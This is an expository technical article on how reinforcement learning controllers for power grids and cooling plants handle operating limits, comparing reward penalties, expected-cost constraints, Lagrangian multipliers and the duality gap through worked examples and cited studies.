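# Hard operating constraints versus reward penalties in reinforcement learning for physical infrastructure

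## Operating limits and the ways to state them to a learning controller

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Engineers have tried it on many infrastructure tasks, including regulating voltage on distribution grids, charging vehicles, managing building energy systems and cooling data centres. Most of the grid work has stayed in simulation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found few trials on real equipment, mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

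In all such plants, the operator requires physical quantities such as bus voltage, line loading or temperature to stay within bounds, called operating limits. (A bus is a node of the grid where lines, generators and loads meet.) A designer can convey a limit to the controller in two main ways. With a reward penalty, the designer subtracts a fixed amount from the controller's score for each unit of violation. With a separate constraint, the designer states how much violation is acceptable and leaves the training algorithm to enforce it, usually through a penalty whose weight, called a multiplier, the algorithm adjusts as it learns. Engineers often call the constraint "hard" and the penalty "soft". These labels can mislead, because constraints range from forbidding any violation to limiting the average amount, and many operating limits are less absolute than they sound.

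### A cooling plant as a reinforcement learning problem

In a plant that cools a hall of computers, a controller might read the sensors and set the equipment every five minutes. The air temperatures, the heat from the computers and the weather outside make up the state. The action is the controller's choice of settings, for example fan speeds and the temperature of the chilled water. After each action the plant moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward, here the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop for power grids. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training changes the policy until it earns high rewards.

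The score that matters is the return, the sum of rewards over a long run or over an episode such as one day. Weather and computing load vary, and the policy may choose partly at random, so the return differs from day to day. Training therefore aims at its average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Short episodes often need no discounting. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021), a simulator for voltage control, uses episodes of 24 hourly steps and adds up the rewards without discounting.

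Nothing in this objective mentions temperature. The policy that scores best on energy alone switches the chillers off.

To represent the ceiling, the designer defines a violation cost, which is zero when the plant meets the limit and grows with the size of the breach. For the cooling plant, a natural choice is cₜ = max(0, Tₜ − Tmax), where Tₜ is the hottest reading and Tmax is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 27 °C, a reading of 28.5 °C gives a cost of 1.5 and a reading of 24 °C gives zero. The sum over the day reflects both how far and for how long the hall exceeded the ceiling. Fan and colleagues define a similar cost for voltage by measuring how far the worst phase at each bus lies outside a band of 5% around nominal, then summing over all buses.

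Under this definition, ten steps at one degree over the ceiling have the same total as one step at ten degrees over, although the second episode may be the one that ruins equipment. If the designer instead counts the steps in violation, the long mild episode counts as ten times worse than the short severe one. The floor at zero is needed because summing the raw difference Tₜ − Tmax would let a cool night cancel a hot afternoon.

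Limits on actions are much easier to handle than limits on states. If a fan must not exceed a certain speed, the designer removes higher speeds from the list of options. But the hall's temperature depends on the action, the physics of the building and a heat load that nobody controls. Su and colleagues call this the primary difficulty in grids, where voltages and line flows respond to actions in nonlinear ways. The choice between a constraint and a penalty matters for limits on states.

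### What the limits look like in practice

ANSI C84.1 is the reference standard for supply voltage in the United States. The Rural Utilities Service's *Voltage Levels on Rural Electric Distribution Systems* (2012), a federal bulletin for rural power companies, quotes the 2011 edition. On a 120-volt base, Range A runs from 114 to 126 volts at the customer's connection, or 5% either side of nominal. Range B runs from 110 to 127 volts. Utilities must design and operate their systems so that "most service voltages" fall within Range A and excursions are "infrequent". Range B covers conditions that arise in practical operation, which utilities must limit in extent, frequency and duration and correct within a reasonable time. The agency defines a voltage level as a ten-minute average and acknowledges that nobody can assure Range A on all parts of a system at all times. ANSI (2020) lists the 2020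 edition, reaffirmed in 2025, as current.

The European counterpart, EN 50160, specifies more exactly how far and how often voltage may deviate. According to a summary of the 2010 edition by the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER, 2016), 95% of the ten-minute average voltages in a week on low-voltage networks must lie within 10% of nominal, and all of them must lie between 15% below and 10% above. The supply may therefore be between 10% and 15% low in 50 of the week's 1,008 ten-minute intervals, or more than eight hours. On medium-voltage networks, 99% of the averages must lie within 10% of nominal, and all of them within 15%.

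Averaging also hides short deviations. One minute at 180 volts followed by nine at 230 gives a ten-minute figure of about 225 volts, well inside the band, even though the customer's voltage was 22% low for that minute. EN 50160 deals with short dips separately, through indicative values. The edition now in force in Britain is BSI's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2025). It lists no change to the supply-voltage band among its significant changes since 2010, and it does not cover abnormal conditions such as exceptional weather, industrial action and temporary arrangements after a fault. A draft of the standard on the site of EVS, the Estonian standards body, states that its values "can be expected to be exceeded on a small number of occasions". National rules can be tighter. CEER reports that France generally applies the same limits to high-voltage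 networks, but for 100% of the time.

A researcher who trains a controller to stay within 10% at every instant has chosen a stricter target than the European standard. That may be sensible, but meeting it uses more energy or adds to equipment wear.

Line ratings depend on duration because the danger is heat. Current warms a conductor gradually, so a load that would damage a line over several hours may do no harm for a few minutes. Grid operators therefore commonly use a continuous rating and higher ratings for short emergencies. In *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with transmission operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) attribute permanent damage and disconnections to prolonged overloads. Temperature guidance for computer rooms often similarly sets a recommended range for everyday running and a wider allowable range around it.

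Other limits allow no violations. Su and colleagues classify power balance at each bus, equipment limits, storage capacities, certain voltages and some stability requirements as hard, and they hold that most constraints in power systems must be met at every instant. They also accept that operators may temporarily allow certain voltage and line-capacity limits to be exceeded. An engineer specifying a limit for a learning controller has to know whether it is hard or can be exceeded temporarily.

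### Four strengths of requirement

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety constraint. Simplified versions of three of them, together with the reward penalty, cover most of what designers do for infrastructure.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning for the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, with certainty | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | The hall never exceeds 27 °C |
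| Every step, with a stated probability | P(cₜ = 0 for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | With δ = 0.01, at least 99 days in 100 pass without a single breach |
| Expected total within a budget | E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d | Averaged over many days, the excess heat adds up to no more than d per day |
| Priced in the reward | maximise E[ Σ (rₜ − w·cₜ) ] | Each unit of excess counts like w extra units of energy |

The probability in the second formula covers the whole day at once. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this joint form in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to require robots to stay in a safe set over the entire horizon. Requiring a 99% chance of no breach at each step separately is far weaker. If breaches at different steps were independent, a day of 288 five-minute steps at 99% each would pass without a breach only about 6% of the time. Real breaches cluster, so the true figure would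 be higher, but still well below 99%.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total violation cost at or below a budget d. This is the standard meaning of the term and the one that matters for multiplier methods. Marchesini and colleagues, like Wachi and colleagues, also apply the name to problems with per-step constraints, so the name alone does not show which strength of constraint a paper uses.

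A reward penalty sets how much a violation lowers the reward, but not how much violation the designer will accept. If the energy saved by running the hall one degree too warm adds more to the reward than the penalty, with weight w, subtracts, the policy that maximizes reward will run the hall too warm.

Limiting an expected total instead of a probability hides the difference between rare, long violations and frequent, short ones. Suppose the cost counts hours above the ceiling. Plant A loses its cooling on one day in 100 and stays hot for all 24 hours, while Plant B runs hot for one hour on 24 days in 100. Both average 0.24 hot hours a day, so a CMDP limit on that average allows both or neither, even though the chance of a bad day is 1% in Plant A and 24% in Plant B.

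Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any unsafe step, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any hot hour can therefore set a budget of 0.05 expected hot hours, which guarantees the result provided the policy meets the budget. This budget is more cautious than the requirement and would rule out plant A, which easily satisfies the 5% limit. Mestres and colleagues note more generally that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probability constraint without being equivalent to it.

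With a budget of zero, the difference disappears in theory. The violation cost is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if breaches have probability zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) relies on the same fact for a single episode, where the total is zero exactly when no state breaks the requirement. In practice, a training algorithm has to estimate the expected total from a finite number of episodes. A hundred simulated days without a breach are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with breaches on up to 3% of days.

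Discounting loosens the budget further, because many algorithms discount future violations just as they discount future rewards. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a breach 24 hours from now has about 6% of the weight of a breach now, even though overheating would damage the machine just as much then.

### What a Lagrangian "hard constraint" enforces

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the violation cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. The method is popular because of a simple property that Wachi and colleagues point out. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the expected total of the combined signal equals the expected total reward minus λ times the expected total cost, so any standard algorithm can optimize it. The probability of a day without a breach does not split into a sum over steps in this way, and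 Wachi and colleagues describe a constraint on it, the joint form, as quite challenging to solve directly. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with an algorithm built to accept such constraints, but they acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind their guarantees.

A Lagrangian method described as a "hard constraint" therefore normally enforces only that an expected total stays within a budget. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that most CMDP methods work on cumulative cost. Su and colleagues group Lagrangian relaxation with penalty functions, as methods that can encourage compliance but not guarantee it. Their example is a voltage controller whose designers summed the excess beyond a 5% band over all buses and applied a Lagrangian method, which they classify as a soft constraint. Even this limit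 on the expected total holds only once training has converged, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* notes of its own Lagrangian learner.

Designers who need certainty that a limit will hold at every step have to add a further safeguard. Su and colleagues list methods that project an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one, or that place a shield or safety layer between the policy and the plant. These methods check each action before the equipment carries it out, but they depend on a model of the plant. Su and colleagues caution that a guarantee that holds in theory can fail if the model differs from the real system.

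Limiting an expected total suits wear that accumulates, and planning or storage problems in which brief deviations do little harm. But it can fail to enforce a limit even when the standard allows some violations. The 95% clause of EN 50160 allows about 50 low intervals in each week. A CMDP with a budget of 50 would admit a controller that produced nine weeks with 20 low intervals and a tenth with 300, because the average is 48, even though the tenth week breaks the standard. Expressing the clause faithfully would mean capping the total in every week with certainty. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this form as stricter than the conventional one based on an expectation.

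## How a penalty in the reward works

Suppose the hall in the cooling plant drifts 1.5 °C above its ceiling. With a penalty weight of 10, the reward program subtracts 15 from that step's score, on top of the energy used. The training algorithm doesn't contain the ceiling. It only compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. The algorithm therefore has to try a setting that overheats the hall before it can learn to avoid it. Heat also builds up slowly, so the penalty may arrive several steps after the setting that caused it, and the algorithm needs many episodes to connect the two.

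### What published penalties charge for

Henry and Ernst (2021), in *Gym-ANM*, present a simulator for distribution grids with renewable generators and storage. Leaving aside some special cases, its reward is

r = −(ΔE + w·φ), where φ = Δt · (sum of voltage excesses + sum of line-flow excesses)

Here ΔE is the energy lost during the step, including renewable output that the controller curtails, and Δt is the step's length in hours. The sums cover every bus and line and count only the amount beyond each limit. All quantities are in per unit, meaning fractions of a reference value. The example grid uses a weight of 1,000 and steps of 15 minutes, so one bus that is 0.01 per unit above its limit for one step lowers the reward by 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 2.5. Losing 10 per unit of power for one step lowers the reward by the same amount, so the designers clearly meant voltage limits to take priority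 over energy losses.

In PowerGym, the voltage-control simulator described earlier, the voltage penalty has no weight of its own, so designers adjust the other terms around it. In the default settings that Fan and colleagues list for a 13-bus grid, the share of power lost in the network has a weight of 10, and each step of a voltage regulator (a transformer with an adjustable output) subtracts 1/33, or about 0.03, from the reward to discourage wear. One bus 0.01 per unit outside the band for an hour subtracts 0.01. Ignoring any change in power losses, moving a regulator one step to correct that excess increases the total reward only if the excess would otherwise last more than three hours or the move also helps other buses. A policy that maximizes this reward will therefore leave some small, brief excesses uncorrected.

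Some penalties also apply inside the permitted band. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang et al., 2021) describes three "voltage barrier functions" for networks that several learning controllers share. The permitted band runs from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, and all three functions are lowest at the nominal voltage, 1.0.

- The L1 shape grows in proportion to the distance from nominal. Earlier work used it most often. Its slope inside the band is so much larger than that of the term for reactive power that controllers may waste reactive power on moving a voltage from 1.02 to 1.00, although both are acceptable. (Reactive power is the part of the power flow that supports voltage without delivering energy.)
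- The L2 shape grows with the square of the distance. It wastes less, but it may be slow to bring back a voltage that has left the band.
- The bowl shape, which Wang and colleagues propose, is steep outside the band and flattens towards nominal.

A thesis on the same problem, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets the bowl statistically. It treats voltages as following a Laplace distribution outside the band and a Gaussian one inside it, which makes the penalty roughly linear outside and quadratic inside. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) tested different barrier shapes with a newer learning method and found that L1 performed best in most experiments, although the bowl is a sensible compromise in theory.

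### Small and large excesses

A linear penalty is ten times as large for a voltage 0.10 per unit outside the allowed band as for one 0.01 outside it, and a quadratic penalty is a hundred times as large. A step-shaped penalty may be the same for both. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, describe a step-shaped reward from an earlier study called GridMind. The controller earned 100 points if every voltage lay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, lost 50 if any voltage lay outside that band but between 0.8 and 1.25, and lost 100 if any lay beyond that wider range. Raising the lowest voltage from 0.81 to 0.94 therefore did not change the reward.

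Thayer and Overbye argue that a controller should receive credit for moving a voltage from 0.93 to 0.945, even though 0.945 is still too low. When they reproduced the GridMind experiment with its step-shaped reward, the controller still fixed the voltages in all 5,000 test episodes without line outages. But it used only two of its 3,125 available actions, so two fixed sets of generator settings were enough to solve the task.

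Two rewards were compared on a harder version of the same 14-bus grid. One was scaled to the size of each voltage movement. The other mainly counted how many buses had moved the right way and was clipped to between −1 and 1. In the best configuration, the scaled reward led to success in 36.2% of the episodes that began with a voltage out of band. The clipped reward led to success in 9.6%, compared with 16.5% for a controller acting at random. The two rewards differed in more than shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding the size of the movement, but discarding it evidently did not help. A simple rule that adjusted the nearest generator did better than both, with a success rate of 40.8%.

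### The weight at which a penalty becomes exact

How large the penalty weight must be depends on what the plant gains by breaking the limit. Let x be the number of degrees by which the hall exceeds its ceiling, with negative values for a cooler hall. Suppose running at x saves 10x − x² units of energy compared with running at the ceiling. With no penalty, the best choice is x = 5, which saves 25 units. If the ceiling is a constraint, the best permitted choice is x = 0. At that point, warming the hall slightly would save energy at a rate of 10 units per degree. This rate is the shadow price of the limit, the reward given up at the constrained optimum to reduce the violation cost by one more unit.

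A linear penalty subtracts w·x from the saving when the excess x is positive. The excess that maximizes reward is then (10 − w)/2 degrees for weights below 10, and zero for weights of 10 or more. A quadratic penalty subtracts w·x², and the best excess is 5/(1 + w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. A step penalty subtracts w for any excess, so the policy that maximizes reward exceeds the ceiling by the full 5 degrees if w is below 25 and stays at the ceiling if w is above 25.

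| Penalty | w = 4 | w = 8 | w = 12 | w = 30 | w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w·x | 3.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic, w·x² | 1.0 °C | 0.56 °C | 0.38 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.05 °C |
| Step, w if x > 0 | 5.0 °C | 5.0 °C | 5.0 °C | 0 | 0 |

The table shows how each penalty responds as its weight rises. It can't be used to judge which penalty is stricter, because the weights have different units in each row (per degree, per squared degree and per breach).

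The linear row is an example of an exact penalty, which in optimization means a penalty that yields the constrained solution once its weight exceeds a finite threshold. When each further unit of violation brings a smaller gain than the one before, the threshold is the shadow price, because any higher weight makes every violation a net loss. With several limits and a separate linear penalty for each, every weight must exceed the shadow price of its own limit. The threshold can be higher than the shadow price if the gains come in large steps. If switching off a whole chiller saves 40 units and puts the hall 2 degrees over its temperature limit, the weight must exceed 20 per degree to prevent it, even if the shadow price at the limit is 10. For some constrained problems, no weight yields the constrained solution, as the next section explains.

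A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it barely penalizes small violations. Violating the limit by a hundredth of a degree saves about 0.1 units of energy but, even with a weight of 99, adds a penalty of only 0.0099. No finite weight therefore removes the violation completely, unless the limit does not bind and the shadow price is zero.

Designers can accept a small remaining excess or tighten the limit to absorb it. With a weight of 99, setting the ceiling about 0.05 °C lower brings the hall back almost exactly to the intended temperature. Henry and Ernst suggest over-restrictive limits for the same purpose, since their reward cannot guarantee that the best policy never violates a limit. In their benchmark, such a margin helped a conventional planner that does not learn. The planner knew future demand and generation exactly but used a simplified model of the grid. Its average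 return was −29.1 when it planned to use lines up to their full ratings, and −14.7 when it planned to use them up to 94% of those ratings.

Shadow prices also change with conditions. If electricity becomes four times as expensive, the saving in the example becomes 40x − 4x² and the shadow price rises from 10 to 40. A linear weight of 12, which was sufficient before, now leaves the hall 3.5 degrees too warm. Rewards for building control are open to this problem. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, gives a representative form in which the energy term follows a time-varying tariff while the comfort penalty has a constant weight. A constant weight that always works has to exceed the highest shadow price the plant will meet. (Measured values for buildings appear in the section on cooling, heating and power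 plants.)

### Why a large weight is not a free choice

In the example, a weight of 1,000 gives the same result as a weight of 12, but in training the choice of weight matters more. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO*, which proposes a multiplier method, that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, and that without such weights these methods produce either persistent violations or overly conservative policies.

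The conservatism comes partly from uncertainty. Changes in weather and computing load prevent any controller from holding a hall at exactly 27 °C, so a policy that avoids penalties has to keep the temperature somewhat below that limit. A heavier penalty weight makes a wider margin worthwhile, which uses more energy.

A large penalty weight also makes the returns noisier. Suppose a policy overheats the hall by one unit on one day in 100, and a better fan setting would save 2 units of energy a day. With a weight of 20, the daily penalty has a standard deviation of about 2 units, so the algorithm can detect the better setting within a few days. With a weight of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 100 units, and the algorithm needs nearly 2,500 simulated days to reduce the uncertainty in the average return to 2 units. Training algorithms use these returns to estimate the gradient, which is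 the direction in which to change the policy, so the noise affects every update. Learned predictions of the return can remove some of the noise, but rare breaches are hard to predict.

Designers sometimes cap the reward to prevent this, but a cap can remove the immediate incentive to reduce a large violation. Henry and Ernst keep every ordinary reward in their example grid between −100 and 100. With their weight of 1,000, the penalty alone brings the reward down to −100 when the voltage and line-flow excesses add up to 0.4 per unit. A total excess of 4 per unit also earns −100, so halving it to 2 doesn't immediately improve the reward.

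### Units and several limits

Constraints measured in different units can produce penalties of very different sizes. In *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025) trained a controller for an air separation plant that produces nitrogen and can store it as a liquid when electricity is cheap. The plant has upper limits of 1,500 parts per million on the impurity of the product, 5 kelvin on a temperature difference in a heat exchanger, and 3,456,000 moles on the contents of the storage tank. Exceeding each limit by 1% gives violations of 15 parts per million, 0.05 kelvin and 34,560 moles. With equal weights, the tank's penalty would be about 690,000 times the heat exchanger's.

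Bloor and colleagues penalize violations of these limits linearly but use a quadratic penalty for missing the tank level required at the end of the day. Missing that target by 1%, or 17,280 moles, gives a squared error of about 300 million. The plant draws roughly 0.3 megawatts, so at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $4 per 15-minute step. The penalty therefore needs scaling factors before it can be combined with the electricity cost in one reward.

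Dividing each excess by its limit, or by the width of the permitted range, removes the worst mismatch in scale. Henry and Ernst use per-unit values for this reason. But excesses of similar size are not necessarily equally important. Henry and Ernst's reward has a single weight for voltages and line flows, so it penalizes 0.01 per unit of excess voltage as much as 0.01 per unit of excess flow. The excess voltage may affect every customer at the bus, while the line may tolerate the extra flow for hours.

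Separate weights would fix that, but the designer then has to tune them together. A controller can lower a high voltage by absorbing reactive power, which increases the current in the lines. Raising the voltage weight can therefore overload the lines, which then requires a higher line weight, and so on. Trying every combination of five values for each of four weights takes 625 training runs, and more if runs are repeated to allow for chance.

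### Jumps near the limit

Exact penalties have a kink at the limit, and step penalties have a jump. Whether a jump does harm can depend on how accurately the training environment reproduces the plant. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hossain, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained to disconnect customers' load after a fault on a 300-bus grid, when stalled air-conditioner motors can hold the voltage down for several seconds. The recovery standard requires voltages to return to 0.8 per unit within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The controller received a large fixed penalty if any voltage was still below 0.95 per unit four seconds after the fault cleared.

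To save time, the researchers replaced the grid simulator with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate it. In their earlier work, the weights on voltage deviation and disconnected load had left a jump in the reward near the recovery limit. The jump didn't affect learning on the grid simulator but seriously disrupted learning on the surrogate, which they attribute to the surrogate's inaccuracy. If the true voltage is 0.951 and the surrogate predicts 0.949, the algorithm receives a heavy penalty for a success and learns from it.

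The researchers changed the weights to remove the jump and added a narrow zone just below 0.95 in which the penalty shrinks exponentially as the voltage approaches the limit. The resulting controller nearly matched the one trained on the real simulator, with an average test reward of −3,860 against −3,829, and needed 97.5% fewer samples from that simulator. The new method also began by imitating an existing rule and trained the surrogate to predict several steps ahead, so these results can't be attributed to the smoother reward alone. Sensor errors in a real plant could cause the same trouble near a jump, but the researchers did not test this.

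### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

Some designers end the episode when the controller breaks a limit. This acts as another penalty rather than a hard constraint, even though the simulation never continues past the breach. The penalty equals the rewards that the controller would have collected in the rest of the episode.

*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in a simulator of a large chilled-water plant. Breaking a hard limit ends the episode, while designers can add soft limits to the reward as penalties. The basic reward is 1/(W/α + 1), where W is the power used and α is about 1,000 kilowatts. It is always positive, so the agent earns more of it the longer the episode continues.

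The hidden penalty for a breach depends on when it occurs. A plant that uses 1,000 kilowatts earns 0.5 per step. In the study's ten-step episodes, a breach on the first step forfeits nine later rewards, or 4.5, while a breach on the last step forfeits nothing. The penalty also rises with efficiency. A plant that uses 500 kilowatts earns about 0.67 per step, so a breach on the first step forfeits about 6. This schedule does not suit a temperature limit, which matters equally throughout an episode. The controller's listed observations do not include a clock, so it could not easily time a breach for the last step, but a controller that knew the time could.

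When there were no limits, all three algorithms in the study learned how many chillers to run. In a harder task, the chilled-water temperature had a limit, and running no chillers or all three ended the episode. Only one algorithm learned the best policy. The harder task also varied the weather, so the early endings may not be the only reason the other two did not learn it.

The method has the opposite effect if rewards are negative. In the cooling plant example, the reward is minus the energy used. If each of ten steps uses 1 unit of energy, a controller that runs to the end scores −10, while one that overheats the hall on the first step, ending the run, scores −1. Training would then favour overheating the hall as quickly as possible. Even when rewards are mostly positive, ending early can cancel other penalties that would have followed, which can give the controller a way to game the reward.

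Henry and Ernst avoid the reversal with an explicit penalty. When the simulated grid collapses, the controller receives −100/(1 − γ) once and nothing afterwards. With their discount factor, γ, of 0.995, the penalty is −20,000. This equals the discounted total of receiving the worst ordinary reward, −100, at every step forever, so no controller can improve its score by causing a collapse.

### How designers choose weights

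Published weights often come with little justification. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) weights energy and comfort at 0.5 each, but equal weights give the two terms equal importance only if their ranges are comparable. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) handles this more explicitly, with separate scaling constants for power in watts and degrees outside the comfort range, and a single weight that divides importance between them. That weight reflects the designer's preference only if the scaling constants are accurate. The same study chose a linear reward because an exponential one would favour comfort, and noted that research had reached no clear consensus on which form works best.

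More elaborate penalty shapes need more weights. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) uses a reward, based on an earlier data-centre simulator, that adds a Gaussian-shaped and a trapezoid-shaped temperature term for every zone. One weight balances the two shapes, and another sets how much energy use counts.

A designer can also train one controller for each candidate weight and compare the results, but the comparison has to measure energy use and violations separately. The return depends on the weight, so a controller trained with a weight of 10 may outscore one trained with a weight of 100 only because its violations were penalized less. Even at a single weight, the return combines the two. The better of two learning algorithms that Henry and Ernst tested achieved an average return of −56.1, but we can't tell from that figure how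 much came from lost energy and how much from broken limits.

A weight that works on one plant may not suit another. For the multi-agent voltage simulator, *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* follows earlier advice and sets the weight on reactive power at 0.01 for a 141-bus network and 0.1 for a 322-bus network. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* also warns that reward weights transfer poorly between buildings, and finds the same problem in conventional controllers that add several goals into one cost. It notes the alternative of taking a requirement out of the reward and enforcing it as a hard constraint outside the learning controller.

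## When a constraint and a penalty give the same controller

A CMDP asks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and violation cost, and d is the budget. The Lagrangian method combines them into one score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by L is the same as ranking them by J_r − λJ_c, the objective of a reward penalty with weight w = λ. The multiplier changes during training, but at any given moment the method is using an ordinary reward penalty. The constraint and the penalty can give the same controller only if the constrained solution is the best policy for some fixed weight.

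### The duality gap

For each multiplier λ, the highest L that any policy can reach is an upper bound on the reward a compliant policy can earn, because a policy within the budget has J_c − d ≤ 0, which makes its L at least as large as its J_r. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum.

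The duality gap is positive in many optimization problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is zero in a CMDP if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

The proof works by changing what the designer optimizes. As a function of the policy's action probabilities, the problem is awkward. Today's cooling setting affects tomorrow's temperature, so tomorrow's reward depends on today's probabilities multiplied by tomorrow's. But the expected total depends on the policy only through how often the plant is in each state s while the controller takes each action a, with later visits discounted:

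ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J_r = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

J_c has the same form, with c in place of r. Both are weighted sums of the visit frequencies ρ, so doubling an action's frequency doubles its contribution. The frequencies must also be physically possible. For example, the plant can only be in a hot state as often as it enters one. These conditions are linear too.

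If a coin toss at the start of each run decides which of two policies to use, the resulting frequencies are the average of the two policies' frequencies. Paternain and colleagues rely on an older result that a single ordinary policy can produce the same averages without the coin toss. So if one budget allows a reward of 6 and another allows 10, the budget halfway between them allows at least 8. A graph of the best reward against the budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, which closes the gap.

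Slater's condition fails when the violation budget is zero, because violation costs are never negative and so no policy can stay strictly below the budget. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program, and the duality gap is still zero as long as some policy satisfies the constraint. In other cases, showing that the gap is zero requires a separate argument.

### What a limited network can lose

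The theorem covers every possible policy, including any mixture of actions in any state. A neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual solution then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λ·B) · ε/(1 − γ)

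for a problem with one constraint. Here B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost per step, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter version of the problem. With both bounds at 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a multiplier of 1, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100. With a multiplier of 50 the bound rises to 51, so it no longer guarantees much. Limits that are expensive to meet are the ones for which network capacity matters most.

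They tested this on a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved exactly for the best policy at each multiplier. It widened when they forced groups of neighbouring cells to share one action rule, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

They also acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet the theorem's assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a controller can spread its fan speeds around one value, but it cannot alternate between a low speed and a high one without also choosing speeds in between.

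The gap can also reopen when the constraint must hold for a range of possible plants. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only as a range. The gap in this example is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst plant in the range can differ between policies, so totals are no longer simple sums over visit frequencies.

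### A plant with two settings

A zero duality gap means that the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value, but training with that multiplier may still produce the wrong policy.

Each day a plant chooses between light cooling, which saves 10 units of energy and has a violation cost of 4, and full cooling, which saves 6 and has a cost of 0. The budget is an average violation cost of 1 per day. If the plant uses light cooling on a fraction x of days, then

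average saving = 6 + 4x, and average violation cost = 4x

The budget requires 4x ≤ 1, so the constrained optimum is x = 0.25. The plant uses light cooling on 25% of days and saves 7 units a day on average.

The Lagrangian for this plant is

L = 6 + 4x − λ(4x − 1) = 6 + λ + 4x(1 − λ)

When λ is below 1, the last term grows with x, so the best policy always uses light cooling and the score is 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1, the best policy always uses full cooling and the score is 6 + λ. The lowest best score is 7, at λ = 1. This equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

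| How the designer states the limit | Days on light cooling | Average saving | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 0.5 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty, w = 0.99 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty, w = 1 | Any share | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| Penalty, w = 1.01 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| Constraint, d = 1 | 25% | 7 | 1 |

No fixed weight leads reliably to the constrained solution. At w = 1, every mixture of the two settings has the same score, so training could just as well settle on 0% or 90% as on 25%. To be sure of staying within the budget, a designer has to choose a weight above 1 and give up one unit of savings per day.

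The multiplier doesn't identify the budget either. With a budget of 2, the plant should use light cooling on half of all days, but the best multiplier is still 1. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a system that has one safe action and one that leads to failure. The right solution takes the failing action 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes this solution optimal, and it makes every other probability of taking that action, from 0 to 1, optimal too.

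The constrained solution with a budget of 1 may not be what the operator wanted. It exceeds the daily limit by the full 4 units on a quarter of days, about 91 a year. If the operator meant that the plant should never exceed the limit, the right answer is full cooling every day, which any penalty weight above 1 produces.

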